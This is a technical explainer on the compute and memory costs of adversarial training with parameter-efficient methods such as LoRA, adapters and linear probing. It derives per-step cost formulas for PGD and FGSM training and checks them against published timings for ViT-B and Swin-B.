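# Compute and memory costs of adversarial training with parameter-efficient updates

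## Adversarial training and frozen backbones: the background

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly by an attacker so that the network misclassifies them. In images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Each training step attacks the network, then trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning was developed separately, to adapt large pretrained networks with fewer resources. It freezes all or most of the pretrained weights (the backbone) and trains a small set of parameters, either added to the network or selected from it. Combining the two is fairly recent. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2024) still presented it as a new task.

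An ordinary pretrained classifier has almost no resistance to adversarial attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports results for ViT-B, the base-size Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes them through 12 blocks of the same design. The pretrained model correctly classified 96.26% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Under an attack that could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%. Adversarially training all the weights (full fine-tuning) raised accuracy under attack to 43.60% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 85.04%.

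Adversarial training takes a lot of GPU time. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of a Swin transformer, a relative of the Vision Transformer, on an A100 GPU. Ordinary training took 2.26 hours, and adversarial training took 13.50 hours.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

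$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the trainable parameters, L the loss and δ the attacker's perturbation. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Papers state it in units of 1/255, which is one brightness level of an 8-bit image, and some write "8/255" as just "8".

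The inner problem has no closed-form solution for a deep network, so attacks approximate one with gradients. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack when the loss is linear in the pixels, but a deep network is only roughly linear near an image, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

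Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π clips the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. PGD-K is the attack with K such steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. Without clipping, those seven steps could move a pixel by 14 levels, which is more than ε allows.

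One training step with PGD-K then goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and labels, and add a small random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Run K attack steps. Each is a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the input gradient, after which the pixels move and the weights stay as they were.
3. Run one update step: a forward pass on the finished adversarial images, a backward pass to get the gradients of the trainable parameters, and a change to those parameters by the optimizer.

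Each batch needs a new attack, even when its images have been used before, because the weights have changed and a perturbation that worked against the old network may not work against the new one. With K = 7 attack steps, the network runs forward and backward eight times per parameter update, compared with once in ordinary training. FGSM reduces K to one but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

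The update step treats the perturbation as fixed data, although it depended on the weights, so the backward pass doesn't have to run through all K attack steps as well. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient at that maximum is then a descent direction for the whole nested problem. Real networks meet neither condition, since ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD only gets near a maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still went down consistently.

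### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack, so it means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Even with more steps, PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defense by dividing its logits (the class scores before normalization) by a constant. This did not change the network's decisions,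 but it made the previously ineffective PGD attack work.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, each with a different loss. FAB also uses gradients, while Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. An image counts toward robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

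AutoAttack is far too slow to use inside a training loop. An image that resists every attack goes through 1,000 forward-and-backward iterations from the two PGD versions (100 for one, and 100 for each of nine target classes for the other) and 5,000 queries from Square Attack. Papers therefore usually train with a short PGD attack and use PGD-20 and AutoAttack for the final test. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B that scored 43.60% under PGD-20 scored 41.16% under AutoAttack.

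### Small updates to a frozen backbone

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the parameter-efficient method that adversarial training papers use most. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze each pretrained weight matrix W and added the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training updates r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. After training, BA can be added to W, so the deployed network has its original shape.

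Yuan and colleagues put rank-32 LoRA on five matrices in each of ViT-B's 12 blocks. Three are the attention layer's query, key and value matrices, each 768 × 768. The other two are the feed-forward matrices, which map 768 features to 3,072 and back. That makes 12 × [3 × 32 × (768 + 768) + 2 × 32 × (768 + 3,072)] = 4,718,592 trainable parameters, or 4.7 million compared with the backbone's 85.2 million.

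Adapters are small modules added inside each block. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each adapter projects the d features down to a smaller width m, applies a nonlinearity, projects back up to d and adds the result to its input.

Other methods add no modules. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only the classification layer and the bias terms, which are the constants that layers add to their outputs. Linear probing trains only a linear classification head on top of the backbone.

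Prompts change what goes into the network. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompts that alter the pixels from prompts that enter as extra tokens (a token is the vector that represents one patch). *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses learned tokens, either at the first layer only (shallow) or at every layer (deep).

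Sparse selection trains a scattered subset of the original weights. Wang and colleagues summed the gradient magnitudes of each weight over one epoch of adversarial training, then masked the updates to all but the weights with the largest totals.

*ReFT* (2024) describes representation fine-tuning, which leaves the weights frozen and edits the hidden representations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The low-rank version, which *HEFT* (2025) also uses, replaces a vector h with h + Rᵀ(M(Rh) + b − Rh). The learned matrix R defines a low-dimensional subspace, and the learned M and b determine the vector's new component in it.

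The share of parameters trained varies by several orders of magnitude across methods. The table's counts for adapters, biases and the linear head come from the layer shapes of ViT-B. Only the counts for full fine-tuning and linear probing include the classification head.

| Method on ViT-B | Trainable parameters | Share of backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 32 (Yuan and colleagues) | 4.7 million | 5.5% |
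| Sparse selection (Wang and colleagues) | 3.1 million | 3.6% |
| Adapters, two per block, m = 64 | 2.4 million | 2.8% |
| Deep prompts, 50 per layer (Jia and colleagues) | 0.46 million | 0.5% |
| Bias terms only | 0.10 million | 0.1% |
| Shallow prompts, 50 (Jia and colleagues) | 0.038 million | 0.04% |
| Linear probing, ten classes | 7,690 | 0.01% |

It is tempting to read the right-hand column as a price list. Whether it is one depends on what a backward pass actually computes.

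### One linear layer, three matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a Transformer happens in linear layers, y = Wx, where x and y each have one column for every token in the batch. During the backward pass, the layer above supplies g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Since y depends on both x and W, the chain rule uses g to compute a gradient for each. Each gradient takes one matrix product, so a linear layer needs three products in total, including the one in the forward pass.

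| Product | Formula | Stored quantity it needs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Wx | W | passes the signal up to the next layer |
| Gradient for the input | Wᵀg | W | passes the gradient down to the layer below |
| Gradient for the weights | gxᵀ | x, saved from the forward pass | tells the optimizer how to change W |

All three products take the same number of multiplications. In Wang and colleagues' setup, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 64 patches plus one classification token, so x has 65 columns per image. For the 3,072 × 768 matrix in a feed-forward layer, each product requires 3,072 × 768 × 65, or about 153 million, multiplications per image.

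The layer below needs the backward product Wᵀg to start its own backward computation. At the bottom of the network, this product is the input gradient, which an attack needs. No other layer uses the second backward product, the weight gradient gxᵀ, so it needs to be computed only when W is being updated.

The memory each product requires matters as much as the multiplications. Passing the gradient down through a linear layer uses W, which is in memory anyway. Computing the weight gradient uses x, which must be stored during the forward pass. Between the linear layers, some intermediate values must also be stored just to pass the gradient down, because the slope of a nonlinearity depends on its input and attention multiplies activations by one another.

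### Where the memory goes

Xiao and colleagues divide the memory of a fine-tuning run into four parts. The weights stay in memory throughout. Activations are the intermediate results, such as the x above, that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Gradients take one number per trainable parameter. The optimizer state consists of the values the optimizer keeps for each trainable parameter from one update to the next. Gradient descent with momentum keeps one value per parameter, while Adam keeps two, a running average of the gradient and another of its square.

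The 85.2 million weights of ViT-B take about 341 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Full fine-tuning needs the same amount again for the gradients, and one to two times that amount for the optimizer state. Activation memory instead grows with the number of images in the batch and the number of tokens per image.

The case for freezing the backbone seems strong in ordinary training. Using LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and reported a 25% speedup. Every step in that run was an update step, whereas adversarial training runs K attack steps before each update. Those attack steps need gradients with respect to the pixels whether or not any weights will change. Which of these costs, in multiplications and in memory, does freezing the backbone remove?

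## Counting the passes in one training step

Freezing the backbone reduces computation by a smaller fraction than it reduces the number of trainable parameters. It only removes the need to compute the backbone's weight gradients. Attack steps don't change any weights, so they never need these gradients, and the whole saving comes from the update step. The more attack steps there are before each update, the smaller the saving is as a share of the training step's total computation.

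### Why the attack has to cross frozen layers

Take a network with n layers, where h₀ is the image and each layer computes hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁). The chain rule gives the input gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, \nabla_{h_n} L$$

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of layer i, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The product has one factor for every layer, including frozen ones. The optimizer does not update a frozen layer's weights, but the layer still affects how a change in the pixels changes the loss. Omitting its Jacobian would therefore give the attack the wrong gradient.

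Training software doesn't build these matrices in full. Backpropagation starts from the gradient at the top and multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian after another. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so this multiplication is the product Wᵀg described above.

*SlimFit* (2023) considers a network of three linear layers with the middle one frozen. Freezing that layer removes only the computation of its own weight gradient. Training the first layer still requires a gradient that is backpropagated through the middle layer's weights. Similarly, an adversarial attack requires the gradient with respect to the input pixels, so backpropagation must pass through every layer, no matter how many are frozen.

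The product of Jacobians cannot be computed once per image and reused, even though most of the weights in it never change, because the Jacobians also depend on the LoRA weights and the layers' inputs. A layer with LoRA has the Jacobian W + BA, which changes at every update. The update also changes the inputs to the frozen layers above it, which changes the Jacobians of any of those layers that contain a nonlinearity or attention. The attack changes the image too, so the second step of PGD needs a new gradient even though no parameter has changed since the first.

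### The cost of a training step

Three quantities are enough to price a training step. For one batch, let F be the cost of the forward pass, G the cost of carrying gradients back through all the layers to the pixels, and W the cost of computing the weight gradients of the whole backbone. (From here on, W alone means this cost and not a weight matrix.) An attack step costs F + G, whichever parameters the user trains. The update step varies:

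| Trained parameters | K attack steps | Update step |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | K(F + G) | F + G + W |
| Small modules at every depth | K(F + G) | F + G, plus the modules' own cost |
| Classification head only | K(F + G) | F, plus the head's own cost |

LoRA, adapters, bias terms and prompts normally belong in the middle row. Their lowest trainable parameters are near the bottom of the network, so the update's backward pass must cross nearly all of the backbone to reach them. The head is on top of the backbone, so with head-only training the update's backward pass doesn't enter the backbone.

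Sparse selection belongs in the top row despite its small parameter count, because Wang and colleagues compute the full weight gradient before masking out most of it. On ViT-B, their sparse method took 1.114 seconds per training step, compared with 1.118 for full fine-tuning. They suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads instead of scattered weights, which could give a real speedup because the software could skip entire blocks of the matrix product.

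The three products in a linear layer take the same number of multiplications, so F = G = W is a reasonable first approximation. If each is one unit, a training step takes 2K + 3 units with full fine-tuning, 2K + 2 with modules at every depth, and 2K + 1 with only the head trained. Compared with full fine-tuning, using modules at every depth saves 1/(2K + 3) of the compute, and training only the head saves 2/(2K + 3).

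| Attack steps K | Full fine-tuning, in units of F | Saving, modules at every depth | Saving, head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | 17 | 5.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 23 | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The absolute saving per update is the same in every row of the table: one W for the modules and G + W for the head. Extra attack steps add compute that freezing cannot remove.

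These figures apply to attack code that computes only the input gradient. Code that also computes weight gradients during the attack, and throws them away, uses more compute than the formulas predict.

### Counting in operations

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, convert these units into operations with a standard estimate. For a network with N parameters that processes D tokens, they count 2ND operations for a forward pass, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. They count another 2ND for a backward pass that computes only an input gradient. A forward and backward pass with weight gradients takes 6ND in total, of which the weight gradients account for 2ND.

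So F, G and W are each about 2ND operations. One training step takes (4K + 6)ND operations with full fine-tuning, (4K + 4)ND with modules at every depth and (4K + 2)ND with the head alone. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10 in Wang and colleagues' setup, with 85.2 million parameters and 65 tokens per image, 2ND is about 11 billion operations. With PGD-7, full fine-tuning takes about 188 billion operations per image, and a parameter-efficient method with modules at every depth takes at least 177 billion.

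He et al. apply the same estimate to language models. One of their comparison methods attacks the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) and trains LoRA modules on both the clean and the attacked text. They estimate 4K·ND for the attack and slightly more than 8ND for the update, noting that the gradients still have to pass through the frozen network to reach the LoRA modules. Updating every weight on both versions of the text would take 12ND. With eight attack steps, LoRA reduces the total from about 44ND to about 40ND, or by 9%. The basic formula gives a reduction of only 5.3% for the same number of attack steps. The reduction is larger here because each training step has two update passes, and LoRA reduces the compute for both.

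The equality of F, G and W is only approximate in a Transformer. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, separated the two halves of the backward pass for a different purpose. They trained language models with different layers on different GPUs, which often leaves a GPU waiting for its neighbor. No other layer waits for a weight gradient, so they scheduled the weight gradients into the idle time. To do this they needed to know the size of each part, and they counted the matrix multiplications in one Transformer layer:

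| Part | Operations per layer |
|---|---|
| F | sbh(24h + 4s) |
| G | sbh(24h + 8s) |
| W | sbh(24h) |

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences in the batch and h the width of the network. The terms with 24h come from the linear layers, which contribute equally to all three parts. The remaining terms come from attention, which multiplies activations by other activations. Those multiplications involve no weights, so both of their backward products count toward G. This makes W the smallest part and G the largest, with G + W = 2F.

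The correction is small for images of ordinary size. A ViT-B that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens and a width of 768, so F is about 4% larger than W, and G is about 9% larger than W. With PGD-7 and modules at every depth, the saving falls from 5.9% to 5.5%. With very long sequences, attention accounts for most of the compute, so freezing the weights saves an even smaller share.

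### What the modules themselves cost

Small modules add their own computation to every pass in adversarial training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for training without an attack. For a d × d weight matrix, full fine-tuning needs 3d² multiplications per token. LoRA of rank r skips the weight gradient of the large matrix but runs two thin matrices forward and backward, for a total of 2d² + 6dr. When r is much smaller than d, this is slightly more than two thirds of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

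An attack multiplies the extra work. Each LoRA or adapter parameter takes part in one multiplication per token in the forward pass, one in the backward pass to the input and one for its own gradient, just as an ordinary trainable weight does. If p is the number of added parameters as a share of the backbone's, a training step costs (2K + 2) + (2K + 3)p units. The saving over full fine-tuning is then

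$$\frac{1}{2K+3} - p$$

The rank-32 LoRA that Wang and colleagues trained on ViT-B for comparison has p = 5.5%. It saves 28% of the operations in ordinary training, 14.5% with a single attack step and 0.4% with PGD-7. With PGD-10, it needs about 1% more operations than training all the parameters. The code can avoid most of this overhead by adding BA to the pretrained matrix before the attack begins, so that the attack steps run on a network of the original size, and separating the two again for the update. This raises the PGD-7 saving to 4.9%.

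Prompts add the most compute per pass, although they have some of the smallest parameter counts, because every learned token goes through every layer above it. Adding 50 tokens to the 197 of ViT-B increases the compute for each pass by about 25%, even though the 50 tokens amount to only 0.04% of the backbone's parameters. With PGD-7, the training step then takes about 20 units, compared with 17 for full fine-tuning. The two take the same compute at 12 prompt tokens. By contrast, training the bias terms adds no compute to an attack step, because the pretrained network already uses them.

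### Testing the formulas on measured times

Training time depends on more than the number of operations, since a GPU also spends time moving data and starting new tasks. Zhao and Bagchi published enough timings to check the formulas against real hardware. They trained Swin-B for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, with PGD-7 as the attack. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours without the attack and 13.50 hours with it. Linear probing took 0.71 hours without the attack and 11.98 hours with it.

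Zhao and Bagchi published only the running times; the split into F, G and W that follows is a new calculation from their numbers. It takes three runs to find three unknowns. In minutes over the whole run:

$$F = 42.6$$
$$F + G + W = 135.6$$
$$7(F + G) + F + G + W = 810$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third leaves 7(F + G) = 674.4, so one attack step on every batch of the run takes 96.3 minutes. The equations then give F ≈ 43, G ≈ 54 and W ≈ 39 minutes. Any three run times would produce some solution, so these values need to be checked by using them to predict the times of runs that the calculation didn't use.

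| Run | Formula | Predicted, minutes | Measured, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, linear probing | 7(F + G) + F | 717 | 718.9 |
| FGSM, full fine-tuning | 2(F + G) + W | 232 | 231.4 |
| FGSM, linear probing | (F + G) + F | 139 | 139.8 |

All three predictions are within 1% of the measured times. The fitted costs also follow the same order as the counts of Qi and colleagues, with W smallest and G largest. But G exceeds F by more than the few percent expected from matrix multiplications alone. The rest of the gap probably comes from operations that mostly move data, which the counts leave out.

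A more direct check leaves out the ordinary runs. PGD-7 takes six more attack steps than FGSM, so dividing the difference in their running times by six gives the time for one attack step. Subtracting that from the FGSM time leaves the time for the update step. Zhao and Bagchi also timed BitFit and adapters, and the same subtraction works for those.

| Method (Swin-B, Caltech256) | PGD-7 | FGSM | One attack step | Update step |
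|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 810.3 | 231.4 | 96.5 | 134.9 |
| BitFit | 779.0 | 199.6 | 96.6 | 103.0 |
| Adapters | 796.4 | 198.3 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Linear probing | 718.9 | 139.8 | 96.5 | 43.3 |

All figures are in minutes over the 40 epochs. An attack step took the same time whether training changed every weight, only the biases or only the head, but the update step took three times as long with full fine-tuning as with linear probing. These results match the formulas' predictions and show that the attack code wasn't computing unnecessary weight gradients.

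Adapters are the exception. As expected, they increased the compute for each attack step, by about 3%, because their extra layers run in every pass. Zhao and Bagchi gave each adapter an inner width one eighth of the layer's. If each block had two adapters, as in the original design of Houlsby and colleagues, they would add about 4.2% to the backbone's parameters, and the formula above would predict a saving of 1.7% with PGD-7, which matches the measured saving. BitFit, which adds no compute to the attack steps, saved 3.9%.

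In their ViT-B runs, one attack step took 83.5 minutes with full fine-tuning, BitFit and linear probing, and 85.7 with adapters. The same arithmetic gives about 41 minutes for F, 43 for G and 35 for W, so the three times are closer to equal than on Swin-B. With PGD-7, BitFit saved 4.7% of the time, adapters 2.7% and linear probing 11%.

These runs all come from the same two researchers, using the same code and the same type of GPU, and different code can give quite different results. But the compute needed for an attack step hardly depends on which parameters are trainable. This follows from the chain rule, so it should hold for any implementation that computes only what it needs.

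### Why linear probing slows down the most

Adversarial training made full fine-tuning 6.0 times slower and linear probing 16.9 times slower. The attack added about 675 minutes to each, but the ratio was higher for linear probing because it took only 43 minutes without the attack, compared with 136 minutes for full fine-tuning.

A step of ordinary linear probing takes time F and an adversarial one takes K(F + G) + F, so the slowdown is a factor of 1 + K(1 + G/F). This is 15 with F = G and seven attack steps, and 16.8 with the fitted values for Swin-B. The attack accounts for 83% of the time in adversarial full fine-tuning and 94% in adversarial linear probing, so a smaller update would save almost no more time in linear probing.

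Ordinary linear probing can take far less compute than even these figures. A frozen backbone produces the same features for an image every time, so the program can run it over the dataset once, store the features, and train the head on them for any number of epochs. *AutoFreeze* (2021) describes a system that does this for the frozen lower layers of a network during fine-tuning. Freezing those layers removes their backward pass, and keeping their outputs in memory or on disk removes the forward pass as well. The system stores outputs only when that takes less time than recomputing them.

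Zhao and Bagchi apparently didn't store features, because their ordinary linear probing took 42.6 minutes, almost as long as the 43.3 minutes for the update step of their adversarial linear probing, which has to run the backbone on new images each time. With stored features, the backbone would have run for one epoch instead of 40, which would have taken about one minute. Adversarial training would then be hundreds of times slower than ordinary linear probing.

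Storing features causes problems even without an attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* that training usually crops, flips or recolors each image at random, so the backbone sees a different image in every epoch. When they applied the same changes to the stored features instead, accuracy fell. They partly solved this by also storing the parts of the features that a flip changes most.

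Stored features can also take up a lot of space. Yang and colleagues calculate that an image's features after the first residual block of a ResNet-50 take up 21.3 times as much space as the image. This matters less for linear probing, which needs only the output of the last layer. For ViT-B, that output is 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes in 32-bit precision, while a 224-by-224-pixel color image takes up about 150 kilobytes.

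Adversarial examples present a harder problem, which no amount of storage solves. Let φ(x) be the backbone's features for an image and V the weight matrix of a linear head. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_\varphi(x)^\top\, V^\top (q - e_y)$$

where J_φ is the Jacobian of the whole backbone, q is the vector of predicted class probabilities and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The head appears in this expression directly and again through q. Each update to the head therefore changes the gradient, the perturbation and the features of the perturbed image, although the backbone is exactly as it was.

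A small change to the head can greatly change the attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose a backbone turns two pixels, x₁ and x₂, into two features, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the loss on some image rises with the head's score, a weighted sum of the features. With head weights of 1 and 0.9, the score has the gradient (1.9, 0.1) with respect to the pixels. FGSM raises both pixels by ε, which changes the features by (2ε, 0). If training then moves the weights to 0.9 and 1, the gradient becomes (1.9, −0.1). FGSM now raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which changes the features by (0, 2ε), perpendicular to the earlier change. Features stored from the earlier attack would train the new head against a perturbation that FGSM would no longer produce.

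The backbone's Jacobian at the clean image doesn't depend on the head, so in principle a program could store that instead. For ViT-B, it would have 768 × 150,528 entries and take up about 460 megabytes per image, more than the network's weights. It would also be usable for only one attack step from the clean image, because that step changes the image and therefore the Jacobian, so the backbone has to run again.

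### Where the lowest trainable module sits

Between modules at every depth and a head alone lies a range of intermediate choices. The backward pass of the update has to go down only as far as the lowest trainable parameter. He and colleagues account for this with a factor ρ, the fraction of the layers that lie above the trainable module. The cost of a training step becomes

$$K(F + G) + F + \rho G$$

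plus the module's own cost. With F = G = W, the saving over full fine-tuning is (2 − ρ)/(2K + 3). If the lowest module sits halfway up the network, that is 50% in ordinary training, 30% with one attack step and 8.8% with PGD-7. Moving the module higher shortens only the update. The attack still starts at the pixels and has to cross everything.

In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) measured the effect without an attack. They trained adapters in a 12-layer version of BERT, a language model. With adapters in every layer, training steps ran 1.33 to 1.60 times as fast as in full fine-tuning, depending on the type of adapter, the length of the text and the batch size. The formula for K = 0 gives 1.5. They then removed adapters layer by layer, starting from the lowest, and each removal made training steps another 4.7% faster. This is also about what one would expect, since one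 layer accounts for a twelfth of G, which is 4.2% of F + G.

In ordinary training, removing adapters from the lowest layers is a worthwhile trade. Rücklé and colleagues' models kept 97.1% of their original performance on a set of language tasks after the adapters were removed from the five lowest layers. With PGD-7, the same twelfth of G is only 0.5% of a training step, so removing five adapters would save less than 3%, plus a little from the shorter forward passes.

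Moving the trainable parts to later layers can also reduce robustness. He et al. trained a single low-rank module at different depths of a language model and attacked the result with a gradient-guided search for harmful text suffixes. The attack succeeded much more often when the module was near the end of the network than when it was early or in the middle. They suggest that by the last layers the perturbation has already spread through the representations, and a small correction can no longer remove it.

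The formula also lets us compare LoRA with a cruder method, training all the weights in the upper half of the network and none in the lower half. The update then needs F, half of G and half of W. With F = G = W, that saves one unit per training step, the same as putting LoRA modules at every depth, before counting the modules' own computation. For ViT-B, the cruder method trains about nine times as many parameters as rank-32 LoRA, but the two need nearly the same amount of arithmetic. With seven attack steps, neither saves more than about 6%.

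## Writing the attack loop, and why published time savings disagree

Two papers compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same task, adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, and got opposite results. Yuan and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with PGD-10 on an RTX 3090. Full fine-tuning took 11.17 hours and LoRA took 8.10, a saving of 27%. Wang and colleagues, on an RTX 4090, measured 1.118 seconds per training step for full fine-tuning and 1.629 for LoRA, so LoRA was 46% slower. Over 40 epochs, that comes to 4.86 hours for full fine-tuning and 7.08 for LoRA.

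Neither result matches the operation counts, which differ by no more than about 1% between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning when the attack has ten steps. Both discrepancies likely come from the code. Yuan and colleagues' baseline probably computed gradients that the attack did not use, and Wang and colleagues' LoRA modules slowed every pass by far more than their arithmetic would suggest.

### Weight gradients that the attack throws away

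PyTorch, the software library behind much of this research, marks trainable parameters with a flag called `requires_grad`. Gradients usually come from calling `loss.backward()`. According to the PyTorch documentation, this call computes a gradient for every parameter whose flag is on and adds it to a stored total, unless the caller names particular tensors. The update step needs these gradients, but an attack step needs only the gradient for the pixels. With full fine-tuning, a plain `backward()` in the attack loop therefore needlessly computes the weight gradients of the whole backbone K extra times per batch.

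A frozen backbone avoids this automatically because its `requires_grad` flags are off. In a PyTorch forum thread, *How does requires_grad work?*, a respondent profiled a network of three convolutional layers. Freezing the middle layer removed one of the three weight-gradient operations but left both operations that passed gradients back to earlier layers.

The waste therefore inflates the time for full fine-tuning but barely affects the frozen runs. With F = G = W = 1, full fine-tuning takes 3 units in each of K + 1 passes, or 3(K + 1) in total, while small modules on a frozen backbone take about 2(K + 1). Freezing then appears to save about a third of the time for any number of attack steps K, but the true saving is about 1/(2K + 3), which shrinks as K grows.

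Yuan and colleagues' times fit the wasteful version. The last column shows each run's time relative to the published baseline.

| Trained parameters (ViT-B, CIFAR-10, PGD-10) | Millions | Hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.15 | 11.17 | |
| Patch embedding | 0.04 | 7.42 | −34% |
| Layer normalization | 0.04 | 7.79 | −30% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.72 | 8.10 | −27% |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 | 8.38 | −25% |
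| Aurora | 0.09 | 11.48 | +3% |
| UniPELT | 11.42 | 13.11 | +17% |

Training only the patch embedding, the layer that turns pixels into tokens, is a clean test because it adds no operations to the network and still requires backpropagation through the whole backbone. It should save 4.3% of training time if the attack computes only input gradients and 33% if the attack computes all gradients. The measured saving was 34%. For LoRA, the extra computation in its modules should reduce the 33% by their share of the parameters, to 27.8%, and the measured saving was 27.5%. LoRA's saving stayed between 27% and 29% on four other datasets and two other backbones.

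Their runs with MART allow a more direct check. MART is a training loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, and it needs an additional forward and backward pass on the clean images in each update. Full fine-tuning with MART took 12.13 hours, so the additional pass added 0.96 hours to the ordinary run. If the updates in the ordinary run took the same total time, the ten attack steps took the remaining 10.21 hours, or 1.02 hours each. An attack step therefore took at least as long as a pass that computes every weight gradient, when it should have taken about two thirds as long. The same subtraction for LoRA gives 0.76 hours for the additional pass and 0.73 for an attack step.

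This is an inference that assumes the MART runs used the same attack. Yuan and colleagues published neither their attack loop nor a link to their code. But it's hard to see how else a frozen backbone could save a third of the time with PGD-10.

If the inference is right, full fine-tuning would have taken about 7.8 hours with attack steps that computed only input gradients. LoRA would have saved only about 0.2 hours by no longer computing gradients for its modules in those steps, which would leave it about 2% slower than full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues report 207 hours for full fine-tuning on four GPUs and 151 for LoRA. By the same calculation, the 207 hours would fall to about 144, so fixing the attack loop would save more time than switching to LoRA.

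Zhao and Bagchi's timings came from a loop without this waste. Full fine-tuning of their Swin-B took 13.5 hours with PGD-7, and BitFit saved 4%. If one line of the attack had been a plain `backward()` call, full fine-tuning would have needed eight complete passes at 2.26 hours each, or 18.1 hours, and the same BitFit run would have appeared to save 28%.

PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* suits an attack because it returns gradients only for the tensors the caller names and adds nothing to the gradients stored in `.grad`. Before the code change *Autograd graphtask trim unnecessary edges (#82544)*, the function also computed the weight gradients of trainable layers and then discarded them. Removing this unnecessary work cut the time from 55.7 to 29.4 milliseconds in the developers' benchmark, which calculated second derivatives of a small network. In older versions, a program can avoid the work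 by switching off `requires_grad` for the trainable parameters before the attack and switching it back on for the update.

Calling `backward()` with a list of inputs is another option, but it runs one operation more than necessary. A reply in the forum thread *Why does autograd.backward go one edge further than `inputs`?* recommends `torch.autograd.grad` when the extra operation matters.

### Small operations in every pass

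Wasted weight gradients make LoRA look faster than it is, so they can't explain why Wang and colleagues found it slower. Full fine-tuning does at least as much work on the backbone as LoRA in every pass, so the LoRA modules must have added at least 46% to the average pass time. Based on operation count, they should have added about 6%.

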